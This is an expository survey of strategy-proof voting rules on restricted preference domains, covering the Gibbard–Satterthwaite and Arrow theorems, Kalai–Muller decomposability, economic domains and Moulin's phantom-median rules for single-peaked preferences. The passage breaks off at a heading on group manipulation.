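# Strategy-Proof Social Choice on Restricted Preference Domains: Kelly's Results and the Surveys Edited by Arrow, Sen and Suzumura

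## Voting rules, manipulation and the impossibility on the unrestricted domain

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and political theory, studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. A long-standing concern in the field is that voters may misreport their preferences to get an outcome they prefer. A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain this way, whatever the others report. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and every preference ordering is allowed, only dictatorships are strategy-proof. In many settings, however, some orderings are implausible, and excluding them may make other rules strategy-proof. Much of the later work examines which restrictions have this effect.

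A group of *n* voters must pick one alternative from a finite set *X*. Each voter has an ordering, which ranks all the alternatives without ties. A profile is a list of orderings, one for each voter, and the domain is the set of admissible profiles. A social choice function, or rule, selects one alternative at each profile in the domain. Its range is the set of alternatives it selects at one or more profiles. The range can be smaller than *X*. For example, a committee choosing among ten candidates may use a rule that always selects one of the same two.

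Some properties of rules come up constantly. Under unanimity, an alternative that every voter ranks first wins. Anonymity means that the outcome stays the same when voters swap ballots with one another. Neutrality is the matching condition for alternatives: if everyone exchanges the places of *x* and *y* on their ballots, the outcome changes accordingly. A rule is dictatorial if there is one voter whose favourite alternative within the range wins at every profile. (A rule that always picks *x* is dictatorial by this definition, since its range contains nothing else. It is a harmless oddity.)

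A voter can manipulate a rule at a profile if submitting a different ordering, while all other ballots stay fixed, yields an alternative that ranks higher in the voter's true ordering than the outcome of voting honestly. The rule is strategy-proof if no voter can do this at any profile. With five voters and three alternatives there are 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles, and a rule that a voter can manipulate at even one of them is not strategy-proof.

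### A manipulation in numbers

With three alternatives, the Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place. The highest total wins. Suppose that there are five voters and that ties go to the alternative earlier in the alphabet. Voters 1, 2 and 3 rank *b* first, *a* second and *c* last, while voters 4 and 5 rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* last.

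| Ballots | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 7 | 8 | 0 | *b* |
| Voter 4 reports *a*, *c*, *b* | 7 | 7 | 1 | *a*, on the tie-break |
| Voters 4 and 5 report *a*, *c*, *b* | 7 | 6 | 2 | *a* |
| All five put their main rival last | 4 | 6 | 5 | *b* |

Voter 4 prefers *a* to *b* and makes *a* win by falsely ranking *b* below *c*. That ballot shows that the Borda count is not strategy-proof. In the last row, *c* comes within a point of winning, even though all five voters honestly rank it last.

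The people who first discussed the Borda count already knew that voters could manipulate it. Suzumura (2002), in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare*, recounts that Pierre-Simon Laplace saw that electors would put the strongest rivals of their favourite at the bottom of the list, which would greatly help mediocre candidates. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the count in the eighteenth century, met the same objection and replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men".

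### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Replacing Borda's scoring with a cleverer rule does not solve the problem of manipulation. Suppose there are at least two voters and the domain contains every profile of strict orderings of *X*. Then any strategy-proof rule on this domain whose range contains at least three alternatives is dictatorial.

The converse is easy. A dictator already gets the best available alternative, and nobody else's ballot matters, so no one has anything to gain.

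The condition on the range is stronger than a condition on the number of alternatives, and the theorem fails without it. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between *x* and *y* by majority. A voter who prefers *x* can misreport only by voting for *y*, which never helps *x*. Majority voting over two alternatives is therefore strategy-proof, and it is also anonymous and neutral. (With an even number of voters, the rule needs a tie-break. Always breaking ties in favour of *x* violates neutrality but preserves strategy-proofness.) Adding alternatives to *X* that the rule ignores does not make it manipulable, because the range is still a pair.

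Changing the form of the ballot does not avoid the impossibility either. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the result from a more general theorem about game forms, which are procedures where each participant chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. The actions might be rankings, points or anything else. Gibbard showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee that every player has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. A dominant strategy is an action that is best whatever the others do. The theorem does not cover procedures that use chance.

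### Replacing one voter at a time

Most of the proofs in this field change one voter's ordering at a time, starting from a profile where the outcome is known and working out after each change which outcomes strategy-proofness allows.

Suppose a strategy-proof rule picks *a* at some profile, and one voter replaces their ordering with another in which everything that was below *a* is still below it. Then the outcome must remain *a*. Suppose instead that it changed to *b*. If the voter ranked *a* above *b* in the old ordering, they still do in the new one, and at the new profile they would gain by submitting the old ordering. If they ranked *b* above *a* in the old ordering, they would have gained at the old profile by submitting the new one. Both cases contradict strategy-proofness. Applying the same reasoning to one voter at a time shows that the outcome is still *a* after every voter has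 changed their ordering in this way. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses the standard name for this property, monotonicity.

Two facts follow from strategy-proofness. First, if *x* is in the range, then *x* wins at every profile where all voters rank it first. This can be shown by starting at a profile where *x* wins and letting the voters switch, one by one, to orderings with *x* on top; *x* still wins after each switch. On the full domain, a strategy-proof rule whose range is all of *X* therefore satisfies unanimity. Second, the outcome depends only on how voters rank the alternatives in the range. Suppose two profiles agree on those rankings and the voters switch from one profile to the other, one at a time. If a voter's switch changed the outcome from *a* to *b*, that voter would rank *a* and *b* the same way before and after, and so would gain from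 a false report either before or after the switch.

The proof that there is a dictator begins in the same way. It starts with a rule whose range is all of *X* and a profile where everyone ranks *a* first and *b* last, so the outcome is *a*. It then moves *b* to the top of each voter's ordering, one voter at a time, until everyone ranks *b* first and the outcome is *b*. No third alternative can be chosen along the way, because no voter has changed their ranking of *a* against anything except *b*. The outcome therefore changes from *a* to *b* at exactly one voter's turn. The remaining steps bring in a third alternative to show that this pivotal voter gets their way however the others vote, first on *a* and then on every other alternative.

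With two alternatives, the argument cannot continue after the outcome flips. Under majority rule with five voters, the pivotal voter is whoever switches third, so the pivot depends on the order of switching.

### Arrow's theorem

The best-known impossibility in the field is older and concerns a more demanding output. A social welfare function assigns to each profile a ranking of all the alternatives, where a rule in the sense above assigns only a winner. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, state Kenneth Arrow's theorem with three conditions. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the social ranking of *x* and *y* to depend only on how individuals rank *x* and *y*. Weak Pareto requires society to rank *x* above *y* whenever everyone does. Nondictatorship requires that there be no individual whose strict preferences society always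 adopts. If there are at least three alternatives and every profile is admissible, no social welfare function satisfies all three. (Arrow's original statement of 1951 contained a minor error, which Julian Blau found in 1957. The version in use comes from Arrow's second edition of 1963.)

Pairwise majority voting shows the source of the difficulty. If three voters have the orderings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, each written from best to worst, then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each by two votes to one. The majority relation is therefore cyclic and does not rank the alternatives.

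Campbell and Kelly (2002), in *Impossibility theorems in the arrovian framework*, list the absence of strategic play among the defining features of Arrow's framework, so nobody in it misreports their preferences. Arrow's theorem is still closely related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on manipulation. Given a strategy-proof rule, one can build a social ranking by moving *x* and *y* to the top of everyone's ordering and ranking whichever one the rule then selects above the other. Many proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem do this and then apply Arrow's theorem to find the dictator. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, verified this approach with a computer proof checker, deriving the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a corollary of Arrow's.

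### Sets of orderings and sets of profiles

Restricting the domain can mean two different things, and the difference matters a good deal for strategy-proofness.

The usual approach restricts each voter's preferences separately. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, give each voter a set of admissible orderings and let the domain consist of every combination of them. This domain is a Cartesian product, so what one voter may report does not depend on what the others report. Single-peaked preferences along a fixed left–right line form such a domain. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction.

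A domain restriction can also apply to whole profiles. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, study the set of profiles at which no alternative Pareto-dominates another, that is, at which no alternative is ranked above another by every voter. One of their motives is a two-stage procedure whose first stage eliminates dominated alternatives. The cyclical profile *abc*, *bca*, *cab* belongs to this set. If voter 2 switches from *bca* to *abc*, the new profile falls outside the set because all three voters rank *a* above *b*. Yet voter 2 may report *abc* when voter 1 reports *bca* and voter 3 reports *cab*. What voter 2 may report depends on the other voters' reports, so the domain is not a product of individual domains. The set of profiles that have a Condorcet winner (an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes) is not a product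 for the same reason, since one voter's switch can turn a profile with a winner into a cycle.

Strategy-proofness is weaker on such a domain, because a misreport counts only if the resulting profile is still admissible. The extreme case is Campbell and Kelly's domain with two voters. To avoid domination, the two must have exactly opposite orderings, so neither can change their ballot alone without leaving the domain. Every rule is then vacuously strategy-proof, because there are no misreports to check.

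The replacement argument also fails without the product structure. It moves from one profile to another through intermediate profiles, which on a product domain are admissible as long as the orderings at both ends are. On other domains, an intermediate profile may fall outside the domain, where the rule is undefined and strategy-proofness does not apply. The search for a dictator sketched above starts from a profile where everyone ranks *a* first, which the non-Paretian domain excludes. Campbell and Kelly point out that the same is true of every earlier proof they list, about a dozen. They had to construct new sequences of profiles that stay inside the domain, sometimes varying the order in which the voters change. They again find that, with at least three voters, a strategy-proof rule with three or more alternatives in its range is dictatorial.

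Campbell and Kelly show by example that the size of the non-Paretian domain does not explain the impossibility, since a larger domain can admit a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule with three alternatives in its range where the smaller one does not. Suppose there are three alternatives and an odd number of voters, and the domain is enlarged by adding every profile at which all voters rank *z* first. The rule picks the majority winner between *x* and *y* at the old profiles and *z* at the new ones. All three alternatives are in the range and nobody is a dictator. A voter at an old profile can change the outcome to *z* only if all the others already rank *z* first. In that case, because *z* does not dominate the current winner, the remaining voter must prefer the current winner to *z* and has no reason to misreport.

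### Kelly and the *Handbook*

Jerry S. Kelly is an economist who works on mathematical social choice theory. According to the Maxwell School's *Jerry S. Kelly* page, he is Distinguished Professor Emeritus at Syracuse University and received his doctorate from Harvard in 1969. Most of the publications listed there are joint work with Donald Campbell. Kelly also compiled the field's standing bibliography, which by Suzumura's account ran to more than 300 single-spaced pages in 2002.

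Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Kotaro Suzumura edited the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare*, published in two volumes in 2002 and 2011. Other authors wrote the chapters relevant to restricted domains. *Strategyproof Social Choice* (Barberà, 2011) surveys the history of the literature on strategy-proofness, emphasizing social choice models. *Domain restrictions* (Gaertner, 2002) reviews conditions on preferences, especially single-peakedness, mainly for their effects on majority voting and Arrow's problem. It separates conditions on combinations of orderings from conditions on the orderings each individual may hold. Campbell and Kelly's chapter proves Arrow's theorem and then relaxes its conditions in search of something satisfactory. Le Breton and Weymark ask whether Arrow's conditions become consistent when alternatives and preferences have the structure economists normally assume,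 for instance when the alternatives are bundles of goods and people always want more of each good.

The same three editors had earlier produced *Social Choice Re-examined*, a two-volume collection published in 1996–97. It includes *Notes on Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions* (Barberà 1996), a twenty-page paper that belongs to this literature although it is not in the *Handbook*. Of the four *Handbook* chapters, only Barberà's is mainly about manipulation. The other three deal chiefly with Arrow's problem or majority voting, and their results apply to strategy-proofness only insofar as avoiding Arrow's impossibility also prevents manipulation.

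## Whether a domain that escapes Arrow's theorem also escapes manipulation

On the unrestricted domain, Arrow's problem and the manipulation problem both end in dictatorship. On smaller domains, one problem can have a non-dictatorial solution when the other does not, because a social ordering must also rank the alternatives that have no chance of winning. A domain is Arrow-consistent if some social welfare function on it satisfies all three of Arrow's conditions. If the winner must always come from a social ordering, a domain is Arrow-consistent exactly when it admits a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule. Without that requirement, neither property implies the other.

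### An equivalence for choices from every feasible set

Kalai and Muller (1977), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, prove the equivalence for one kind of voting procedure. All voters share one set Ω of admissible strict orderings, and their ballots must also belong to Ω. (The restriction on ballots matters because, as Blin and Satterthwaite had shown, single-peaked preferences alone do not protect majority rule if voters may submit any ordering.) The procedure takes a profile and a feasible set, which can be any nonempty subset of *X*, and picks one member of that set. It never picks *y* if the set contains an *x* that everyone prefers to *y*. It also satisfies independence of non-optimal alternatives, which means that an alternative that wins from one set also wins from every smaller set containing it.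 Such a procedure is dictatorial if one voter's favourite feasible alternative wins from every feasible set at every profile.

A strategy-proof procedure defines a social ranking that places *x* above *y* when the procedure picks *x* from {*x*, *y*}. This ranking has no cycles, because the alternative chosen from {*x*, *y*, *z*} must also be chosen from both pairs that contain it. The ranking also satisfies Arrow's independence condition, because a voter who could change which of *x* and *y* is chosen from the pair without changing their own ranking of the two could manipulate the procedure.

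To construct a voting procedure from a social ordering, let the procedure pick the feasible alternative ranked highest in that ordering. Suppose there are two voters, and voter 1, who prefers *y* to *x*, changes the winner from *x* to *y* by misreporting. Voter 2 must prefer *x*, since otherwise weak Pareto would have put *y* above *x* before the misreport. The social ranking of *x* and *y* has changed, so by independence voter 1 must have changed their report on that pair, and now ranks *x* above *y*. But then both ballots favour *x*, so weak Pareto puts *x* above *y* in the social ordering, which contradicts *y* winning.

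This last argument fails with three voters. Suppose that Ω contains just one ordering and its reverse, and that society follows the minority on every pair. This function satisfies independence and weak Pareto and has no dictator, but a voter in the majority can get their preferred outcome by reporting the reverse of their true ordering.

Kalai and Muller get around the problem by showing that the number of voters makes no difference to whether a domain is Arrow-consistent. Going up from two voters is easy, since the function can ignore everyone else. Going down from *n* voters, where *n* is at least four, they make two voters share a ballot, which leaves a function of *n* − 1 ballots. If every such merger produced a dictatorship, one and the same voter would dictate whenever any two voters agreed. On any single pair of alternatives some two voters always do agree, so by independence that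 voter would dictate everywhere. Hence at least one merger leaves a non-dictatorial function. The step from three voters to two takes more cases, and minority rule needs an argument of its own. (Later work proves a similar reduction for rules that choose only from *X*.)

This means that the theorem guarantees very little sharing of power. Its procedure for a hundred voters may ignore ninety-eight of them. In *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences*, Blair and Muller characterize the domains on which every voter can have some power, and derive Kalai and Muller's result as a corollary.

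### Decomposability

To determine whether a set Ω is Arrow-consistent with two voters, it is enough to track which pairs each voter controls. Voter 1 is decisive for the ordered pair (*x*, *y*) if society ranks *x* above *y* whenever voter 1 does. Let *R* be the set of pairs for which voter 1 is decisive. It always includes the trivial pairs, which all orderings in Ω rank the same way. If *R* contains only these pairs, voter 2 is a dictator, and if *R* contains every ordered pair, voter 1 is a dictator.

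Control over one pair can force control over another. Suppose that neither *x* against *y* nor *x* against *z* is trivial. Then *R* must satisfy two conditions:

1. If Ω contains both *xyz* and *yzx*, then (*x*, *y*) in *R* implies (*x*, *z*) in *R*, and (*z*, *x*) in *R* implies (*y*, *x*) in *R*.
2. If Ω contains *xyz*, then (*x*, *y*) and (*y*, *z*) in *R* together imply (*x*, *z*) in *R*, and (*z*, *x*) in *R* implies that *R* contains (*y*, *x*) or (*z*, *y*).

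Suppose voter 1 has the ordering *xyz*, voter 2 has the ordering *yzx*, and voter 1 is decisive for (*x*, *y*). Society then ranks *x* above *y*, and it ranks *y* above *z* because both voters do. By transitivity it ranks *x* above *z*, although only voter 1 does, so voter 1 is also decisive for (*x*, *z*). The other implications follow from similar profiles.

Kalai and Muller call Ω decomposable if some *R* satisfies both conditions and lies strictly between the set of trivial pairs and the set of all ordered pairs. They prove that Ω is Arrow-consistent exactly when it is decomposable.

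Suppose the domain contains all six orderings of three alternatives. If voter 1 is decisive for (*a*, *b*), repeated use of condition 1 shows that voter 1 is also decisive for (*a*, *c*), (*b*, *c*), (*b*, *a*), (*c*, *a*) and (*c*, *b*), in that order. Voter 1 is then decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator.

Now let Ω contain only *abc*, *bac*, *bca* and *cba*, the single-peaked orderings on a line that runs from *a* through *b* to *c*. The chain again goes from (*a*, *b*) to (*a*, *c*) to (*b*, *c*), but the next step would need the ordering *cab*, which Ω lacks. So *R* can consist of those three pairs, and condition 2 holds too. Voter 2 is decisive for the same three pairs. Society therefore ranks one alternative above another to its right whenever at least one voter does. The social ordering is whichever of the two ballots comes first in the list *abc*, *bac*, *bca*, *cba*.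 If the ballots are *bca* and *cba*, for instance, then *b* wins from the full set and *c* wins from {*a*, *c*}. When all three alternatives are feasible, the leftmost peak wins. A voter whose peak lies further right can change the outcome only by moving it further left, which that voter would like less.

Single-peakedness is a stronger restriction than this function needs, because the function still works when *acb* is added to the domain. It can produce a cycle only if both voters rank *c* above *a* and one of them also ranks *a* above *b*. That voter's ordering would have to be *cab*, which the domain still excludes. With three alternatives, leaving out a single ordering is therefore enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

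Checking by hand soon becomes tedious with more alternatives. Each ordered pair is either in *R* or not, so the search suits integer programming, and *Integer Programming and Arrovian Social Welfare Functions* restates the condition as an integer program.

### When there is only one choice to make

The equivalence depends heavily on independence of non-optimal alternatives. Busetto and Codognato (2009), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Strategy-Proof and Non-Dictatorial Social Choice Functions*, show that a procedure satisfies this condition if and only if some social welfare function underlies its choices, so the theorem covers only procedures that pick the top of a social ordering. A rule that chooses only once, from *X*, makes no choices from smaller feasible sets with which that choice must be consistent. For such rules, there are counterexamples to both directions of the equivalence.

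Suppose there are six alternatives, and everyone prefers each of *a*, *b* and *c* to each of *d*, *e* and *f*, with no other restriction. This domain is Arrow-consistent, because society can follow voter 1's ranking of the upper three and voter 2's ranking of the lower three. But voter 2's ranking of the lower three never affects which alternative wins. A unanimous strategy-proof rule cannot pick *d*, *e* or *f*. If it did, the voters could switch one by one to orderings with *a* on top, until unanimity required the rule to pick *a*. The voter whose switch first moved the outcome into the upper three would have gained by a false report. The rule therefore chooses among *a*, *b* and *c*, where preferences are unrestricted, so it is dictatorial by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

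For the opposite case, suppose a town must decide whether to build a library and whether to build a pool, and each voter's view on one does not depend on what happens to the other. There are four outcomes, and voters may rank any three of them in any of the six possible orders. By Arrow's theorem, each triple has a dictator. Any two triples share a pair of outcomes, so the same voter is the dictator on every triple, and the domain is not Arrow-consistent. Yet with an odd number of voters, separate majority votes on the library and the pool are strategy-proof, treat all voters alike and can produce all four outcomes.

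A possibility or impossibility theorem about social orderings does not necessarily settle whether a usable voting rule exists.

### Maskin, Ritz and infinite sets of alternatives

Eric Maskin worked on the same questions in the mid-1970s, in papers and a Harvard thesis that remained unpublished. According to Kalai and Muller, he at first assumed anonymity. Under that assumption he characterized the domains that admit a two-person social welfare function, reduced the *n*-person problem to one with two, three or five people, depending on *n*, and proved the equivalence with nonmanipulability. He later replaced anonymity with nondictatorship, independently of Kalai and Muller. His proof also assumed positive association, which rules out perverse responses like those of minority rule. Kalai and Muller could drop that assumption because they had reduced the problem to two voters.

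Both treatments leave out indifference. Ritz (1981), in *Restricted Domains, Arrow Social Welfare Functions*, allows it, gives each person their own set of admissible preferences, and lets the procedure select a set of alternatives instead of one. Indifference creates a new difficulty. When a group divides a cake, someone may be able to shift cake between two others by changing a ballot while their own slice stays the same. They gain nothing directly, but they can now take bribes or make threats. Ritz calls a procedure noncorruptible if nobody can change the outcome in this way without changing its value to themselves. With this condition added, the equivalence with Arrow's problem holds again, though Ritz proves it only for social welfare functions that satisfy positive association. The reduction to two people is also incomplete in this setting, so Ritz characterizes the domains only for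 the two-person case. (If only the social ordering may contain ties, a stricter form of decomposability characterizes the domains, as Busetto, Codognato and Tonin, in *Nondictatorial Arrovian Social Welfare Functions*, show.)

Kalai and Muller did not say whether *X* had to be finite. Busetto and Codognato found that their result on social welfare functions holds either way, but the one on voting procedures does not. Let Ω contain two orderings, one of which, *P*, has no best alternative, as when the alternatives are the whole numbers and more is always better. If society adopts *P* unless both voters report the other ordering, all of Arrow's conditions hold. But when everyone has the ordering *P*, whatever the procedure picks from *X*, there is something that everyone prefers. The trouble here is not manipulation, just that there is nothing to choose. Requiring choices only from finite feasible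 sets restores the theorem. Alternatively, one can keep infinite feasible sets and admit all orderings that are single-peaked along a line with two endpoints, provided that each ordering really has a peak. (Arrow's own definition of single-peakedness does not guarantee one.)

### Free triples and saturating domains

The library example relied on free triples, which are sets of three alternatives that voters may rank in any way. Blau found an error in Arrow's original theorem, which assumed only that there was at least one free triple. As Barberà and colleagues explain, one is not enough when there are more than three alternatives. Le Breton and Weymark give an example close to Blau's, with two people and four alternatives. Person 1 always ranks *w* first, person 2 always ranks it last, and both rank *x*, *y* and *z* freely. Society follows person 1 on *x*, *y* and *z* and puts *w* at the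 bottom. Person 1 is a dictator on the free triple but loses every comparison that involves *w*. Blau corrected the theorem by requiring every triple to be free.

In 1979 Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite found a weaker condition that is sufficient for impossibility when everyone has the same set of admissible orderings. Two pairs of alternatives are connected if a chain of pairs leads from one to the other and each pair in the chain forms a free triple with the next. A domain is saturating if it has at least two nontrivial pairs and all its nontrivial pairs are connected. By Arrow's theorem, each free triple has a dictator. Neighbouring triples in the chain share two alternatives, so the same person is dictator over all the nontrivial pairs. Everyone agrees on the trivial pairs. The condition is not necessary for impossibility. Single-peaked domains fail it because they have no free triples,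 since the middle one of any three points on the line is never ranked last.

### Economic domains

In their survey, Le Breton and Weymark apply this method to the preferences that economists usually assume and find that Arrow's theorem still holds in most cases. When the alternatives are bundles of two or more public goods, and preferences are continuous, convex and always favour more of each good, the domain is saturating. A pair is trivial if one bundle has at least as much of every good as the other and more of some, but all other pairs can be connected through bundles chosen far out along the axes. Expected-utility preferences over lotteries with three or more prizes are also saturating, as are preferences that rank points in two or more dimensions by their distance from an ideal point. A narrow exception arises with only two goods when all indifference curves are straight lines, because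 society can then adopt the preference with the median slope.

James Redekop showed that any common domain of continuous, monotonic preferences over public goods that escapes Arrow's theorem must be small in a topological sense. A domain is too varied to escape if it contains preferences arbitrarily close to every continuous, monotonic preference that agrees with some finite list of strict comparisons.

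With private goods, selfish people do not share a common domain, because each cares about a different part of the allocation. Georges Bordes and Le Breton therefore introduced hypersaturating domains, which have a richer supply of free triples and meet a further condition on trivial pairs. If a person always prefers *x* to *y*, there must be a third alternative that the person can rank between them, and can also rank above or below each. Selfish preferences with this property again lead to dictatorship. The usual preferences over private goods have it as long as nobody can end up with nothing. An empty bundle is worse than every other bundle, so no third alternative can meet the condition. Kim Border used this exception to construct a social welfare function without an overall dictator, but one person still decides every comparison in which everyone gets something. Barberà and colleagues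 find that escapes from Arrow's theorem on economic domains generally retain such partial dictators.

Feasibility constraints change the proof of Arrow's theorem more than its conclusion. When *n* people each receive one of *n* objects and care only about their own, Arrow's impossibility holds for four or more people. With three people there are six assignments, which split into two free triples, and each triple can have its own dictator. In a two-person exchange economy with two goods, no triple is free for both people, but chains of triples that are free for one or the other still lead to a dictator over the allocations where both have some of each good. The conclusion changes if, at each profile, everyone has the same preferences over their own consumption. Society can then rank equal division first and follow person 1's preferences on everything else. This domain is not a product of individual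 domains, since one person's preferences determine everyone else's.

Arrow's conditions are easier to satisfy together when society selects a set of best alternatives from each feasible set and only some sets can be feasible. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, give the example of exchange economies in which each feasible set contains the ways of dividing some fixed total of goods. Giving everyone an equal share and selecting the competitive market outcomes satisfies all the conditions. But the condition that links choices across feasible sets places no restriction here, because no division of one total is also a division of another. Le Breton and Weymark note that the competitive market solution is not implementable on standard economic domains, so no procedure can guarantee its outcomes when participants act strategically in their own interest.

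## Single-peaked preferences and median rules

Arrow's theorem does not hold on the domain of single-peaked preferences, which also allows a large family of strategy-proof rules. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin found a formula that covers every such rule that depends only on the voters' peaks.

Single-peakedness on a line, or axis, means that a voter prefers *x* to *y* whenever *x* lies between *y* and the voter's peak. It doesn't restrict how the voter ranks options on opposite sides of the peak. Someone whose ideal park budget is 5 million must prefer 6 to 8 and 4 to 1, but may rank 4 and 8 either way. Duncan Black proposed the condition in 1948 for choices such as setting the level of a public good or electing a candidate from a left–right spectrum.

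If four alternatives lie on the axis in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, eight of the 24 orderings are single-peaked:

| Peak | Admissible orderings |
|---|---|
| *a* | *abcd* |
| *b* | *bacd*, *bcad*, *bcda* |
| *c* | *cbad*, *cbda*, *cdba* |
| *d* | *dcba* |

The worst alternative must be one of the two ends, because any other point is either the peak or lies between the peak and an end. Once that alternative is removed, the next-worst must be an end of what remains, and so on until only the peak is left. With *m* alternatives there are therefore 2^(*m*−1) single-peaked orderings. For ten alternatives, 512 of the more than 3.6 million possible orderings are single-peaked.

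### The median and the mean

Suppose the number of voters is odd and the rule selects the median peak. A voter whose peak is the median has nothing to gain by misreporting it. If a voter's peak lies to the left of the median, reporting another point left of the median doesn't change the outcome, and reporting a point to the right can only move the median further from the voter's peak. The same argument, with left and right reversed, applies to voters whose peaks lie to the right of the median, so the rule is strategy-proof.

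The mean is not strategy-proof. If the peaks are 2, 5 and 9, the mean is 5⅓, and the voter with peak 5 can bring it to exactly 5 by reporting 4. A ballot moves the mean more the farther it lies from it, so voters can gain by exaggerating. The median depends only on how many ballots lie on each side of it, so a voter who reports a more extreme peak on the same side doesn't change it.

The median peak is also the Condorcet winner. The median voter and everyone whose peak is to the left prefer it to anything on its right, and they form a majority. The same argument works for alternatives on its left.

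With an even number of voters, there may be two middle peaks. One remedy is to add a ballot at a point on the line fixed in advance. The argument for the median still works because this ballot doesn't depend on how anyone votes.

### Phantom ballots

This device can use more than one extra ballot. When *n* voters report their peaks, the rule adds *n* − 1 fixed ballots and selects the median of all 2*n* − 1. Moulin proved that rules of this form are exactly those that are strategy-proof, anonymous and Pareto efficient when all single-peaked preferences are admissible. Kim Border and J. S. Jordan later interpreted the fixed ballots as the peaks of "phantom" voters, a name still in use.

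Three voters need two phantoms. On a line from 0 to 10, with peaks at 2, 5 and 9, the outcome depends on where the phantoms are:

| Phantoms | All five ballots in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0, 2, 5, 9, 10 | 5 |
| 4 and 7 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5 |
| 6 and 7 | 2, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 2, 5, 9 | 2 |

Phantoms at opposite ends cancel out and leave the ordinary median. Two phantoms at the left end make the rule always select the leftmost peak. With phantoms at 6 and 7, the outcome is nobody's peak, but it is efficient because moving it in either direction would make some voter worse off. There are fewer phantoms than voters, so the outcome always lies between the lowest and the highest peak.

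With *n* + 1 phantoms this is no longer guaranteed. If four phantoms are at 3, 6, 7 and 8, and all three voters have their peak at 1, the median of the seven ballots is 3, although everyone would prefer 1. This rule is still strategy-proof and anonymous, but it never selects anything below 3 or above 8.

The positions of the phantoms can change the outcome considerably. Suppose three voters divide a budget of 10 between two projects, and the line shows how much goes to the first. One voter wants 0 and two want 10. The ordinary median gives the first project everything. Evenly spaced phantoms, at 3⅓ and 6⅔, give it 6⅔, which matches the share of voters who support it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes this rule as an approximation to the average of the peaks, so it keeps some of the mean's appeal without giving voters an incentive to exaggerate. *New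 Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) reports that Freeman and colleagues proved that no other anonymous, continuous and strategy-proof method divides a budget proportionally in this sense.

### The min-max formula

Moulin's more general formula drops anonymity. It assigns a point *a*(*S*) on the line to every group *S* of voters, including the empty group and the group of all *n* voters. Larger groups get points at least as far left as the smaller groups they contain. The outcome is

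min over all groups *S* of max{*a*(*S*), the peaks of the members of *S*}.

For each group *S*, the rule takes the rightmost point among its members' peaks and the group's fixed point *a*(*S*), then selects the leftmost of these points across all groups. The value of *a*(*S*) measures the group's power. By reporting peaks at or to the left of *a*(*S*), its members can guarantee that the outcome lies no further right than *a*(*S*), whatever everyone else does.

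Suppose there are two voters on the line from 0 to 10. Let *a* be 10 for the empty group, 3 for voter 1 alone, 8 for voter 2 alone and 0 for both together. If voter 1's peak is 2 and voter 2's is 9, the formula gives min{10, 3, 9, 9} = 3. If they exchange peaks, it gives min{10, 9, 8, 9} = 8. In both cases the outcome is within one point of voter 1's peak. Changing *a* to 0 for voter 1 alone and 10 for voter 2 alone would make voter 1 a dictator.

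Weymark's *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (2011) fills in a proof that Moulin had only outlined. With one voter, a strategy-proof rule must choose the voter's best alternative in the rule's range. If the range is an interval from α to β, that alternative is the point nearest the voter's peak, or min{β, max{α, peak}}. The proof then adds a voter. When the newcomer's ballot is fixed, the others face a min-max rule whose parameters may depend on that ballot. Each parameter is the outcome when the original voters in *S* report the left end and the rest report the right end. With those reports fixed, the newcomer faces a one-voter rule, so substituting the one-voter formula for each parameter gives the min-max formula for the larger electorate.

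Anonymity makes *a*(*S*) depend only on the size of the group, which reduces the 2^*n* parameters to *n* + 1. Weymark shows that the min-max formula then selects the median of the peaks and these *n* + 1 numbers. For phantoms at 6 and 7, the numbers are 10 for the empty group, 7 for one voter, 6 for two and 0 for all three. With peaks at 2, 5 and 9, the smallest of the eight maxima is 6, which comes from the group with peaks 2 and 5 and matches the table.

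Pareto efficiency requires the empty group's number to be the right end of the line and the whole electorate's to be the left end. In the anonymous case these two phantoms cancel, so *n* − 1 are enough. (Unanimity has the same effect as efficiency here, because a strategy-proof rule that satisfies it has every alternative in its range.)

The min-max form and the form with *n* + 1 phantoms need one more assumption: the rule must be tops-only, so that it depends on nothing but the peaks. Efficiency implies this, which is why the list of conditions for *n* − 1 phantoms does not mention it. Without efficiency it can fail. Let an odd number of voters choose between 0 and 10 by majority, with everything in between out of contention. Voting honestly is optimal, but a voter whose peak is 5 might prefer either end, and the peak does not reveal which. (Barberà (2008), in *Group strategy-proof social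 choice functions*, states the theorem for *n* + 1 phantoms without the assumption, and this vote is a counterexample to that version.)

Weymark proves that a strategy-proof rule on the full single-peaked domain is tops-only exactly when its range has no gaps. If the range has a gap, every voter's peak could be a point *y* inside it, with *x* and *z* the nearest points of the range on the left and right. The rule must then choose *x* or *z*, whichever the voters all prefer. Either preference is possible with every peak at *y*, so the outcome depends on more than the peaks.

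### Manipulation by groups

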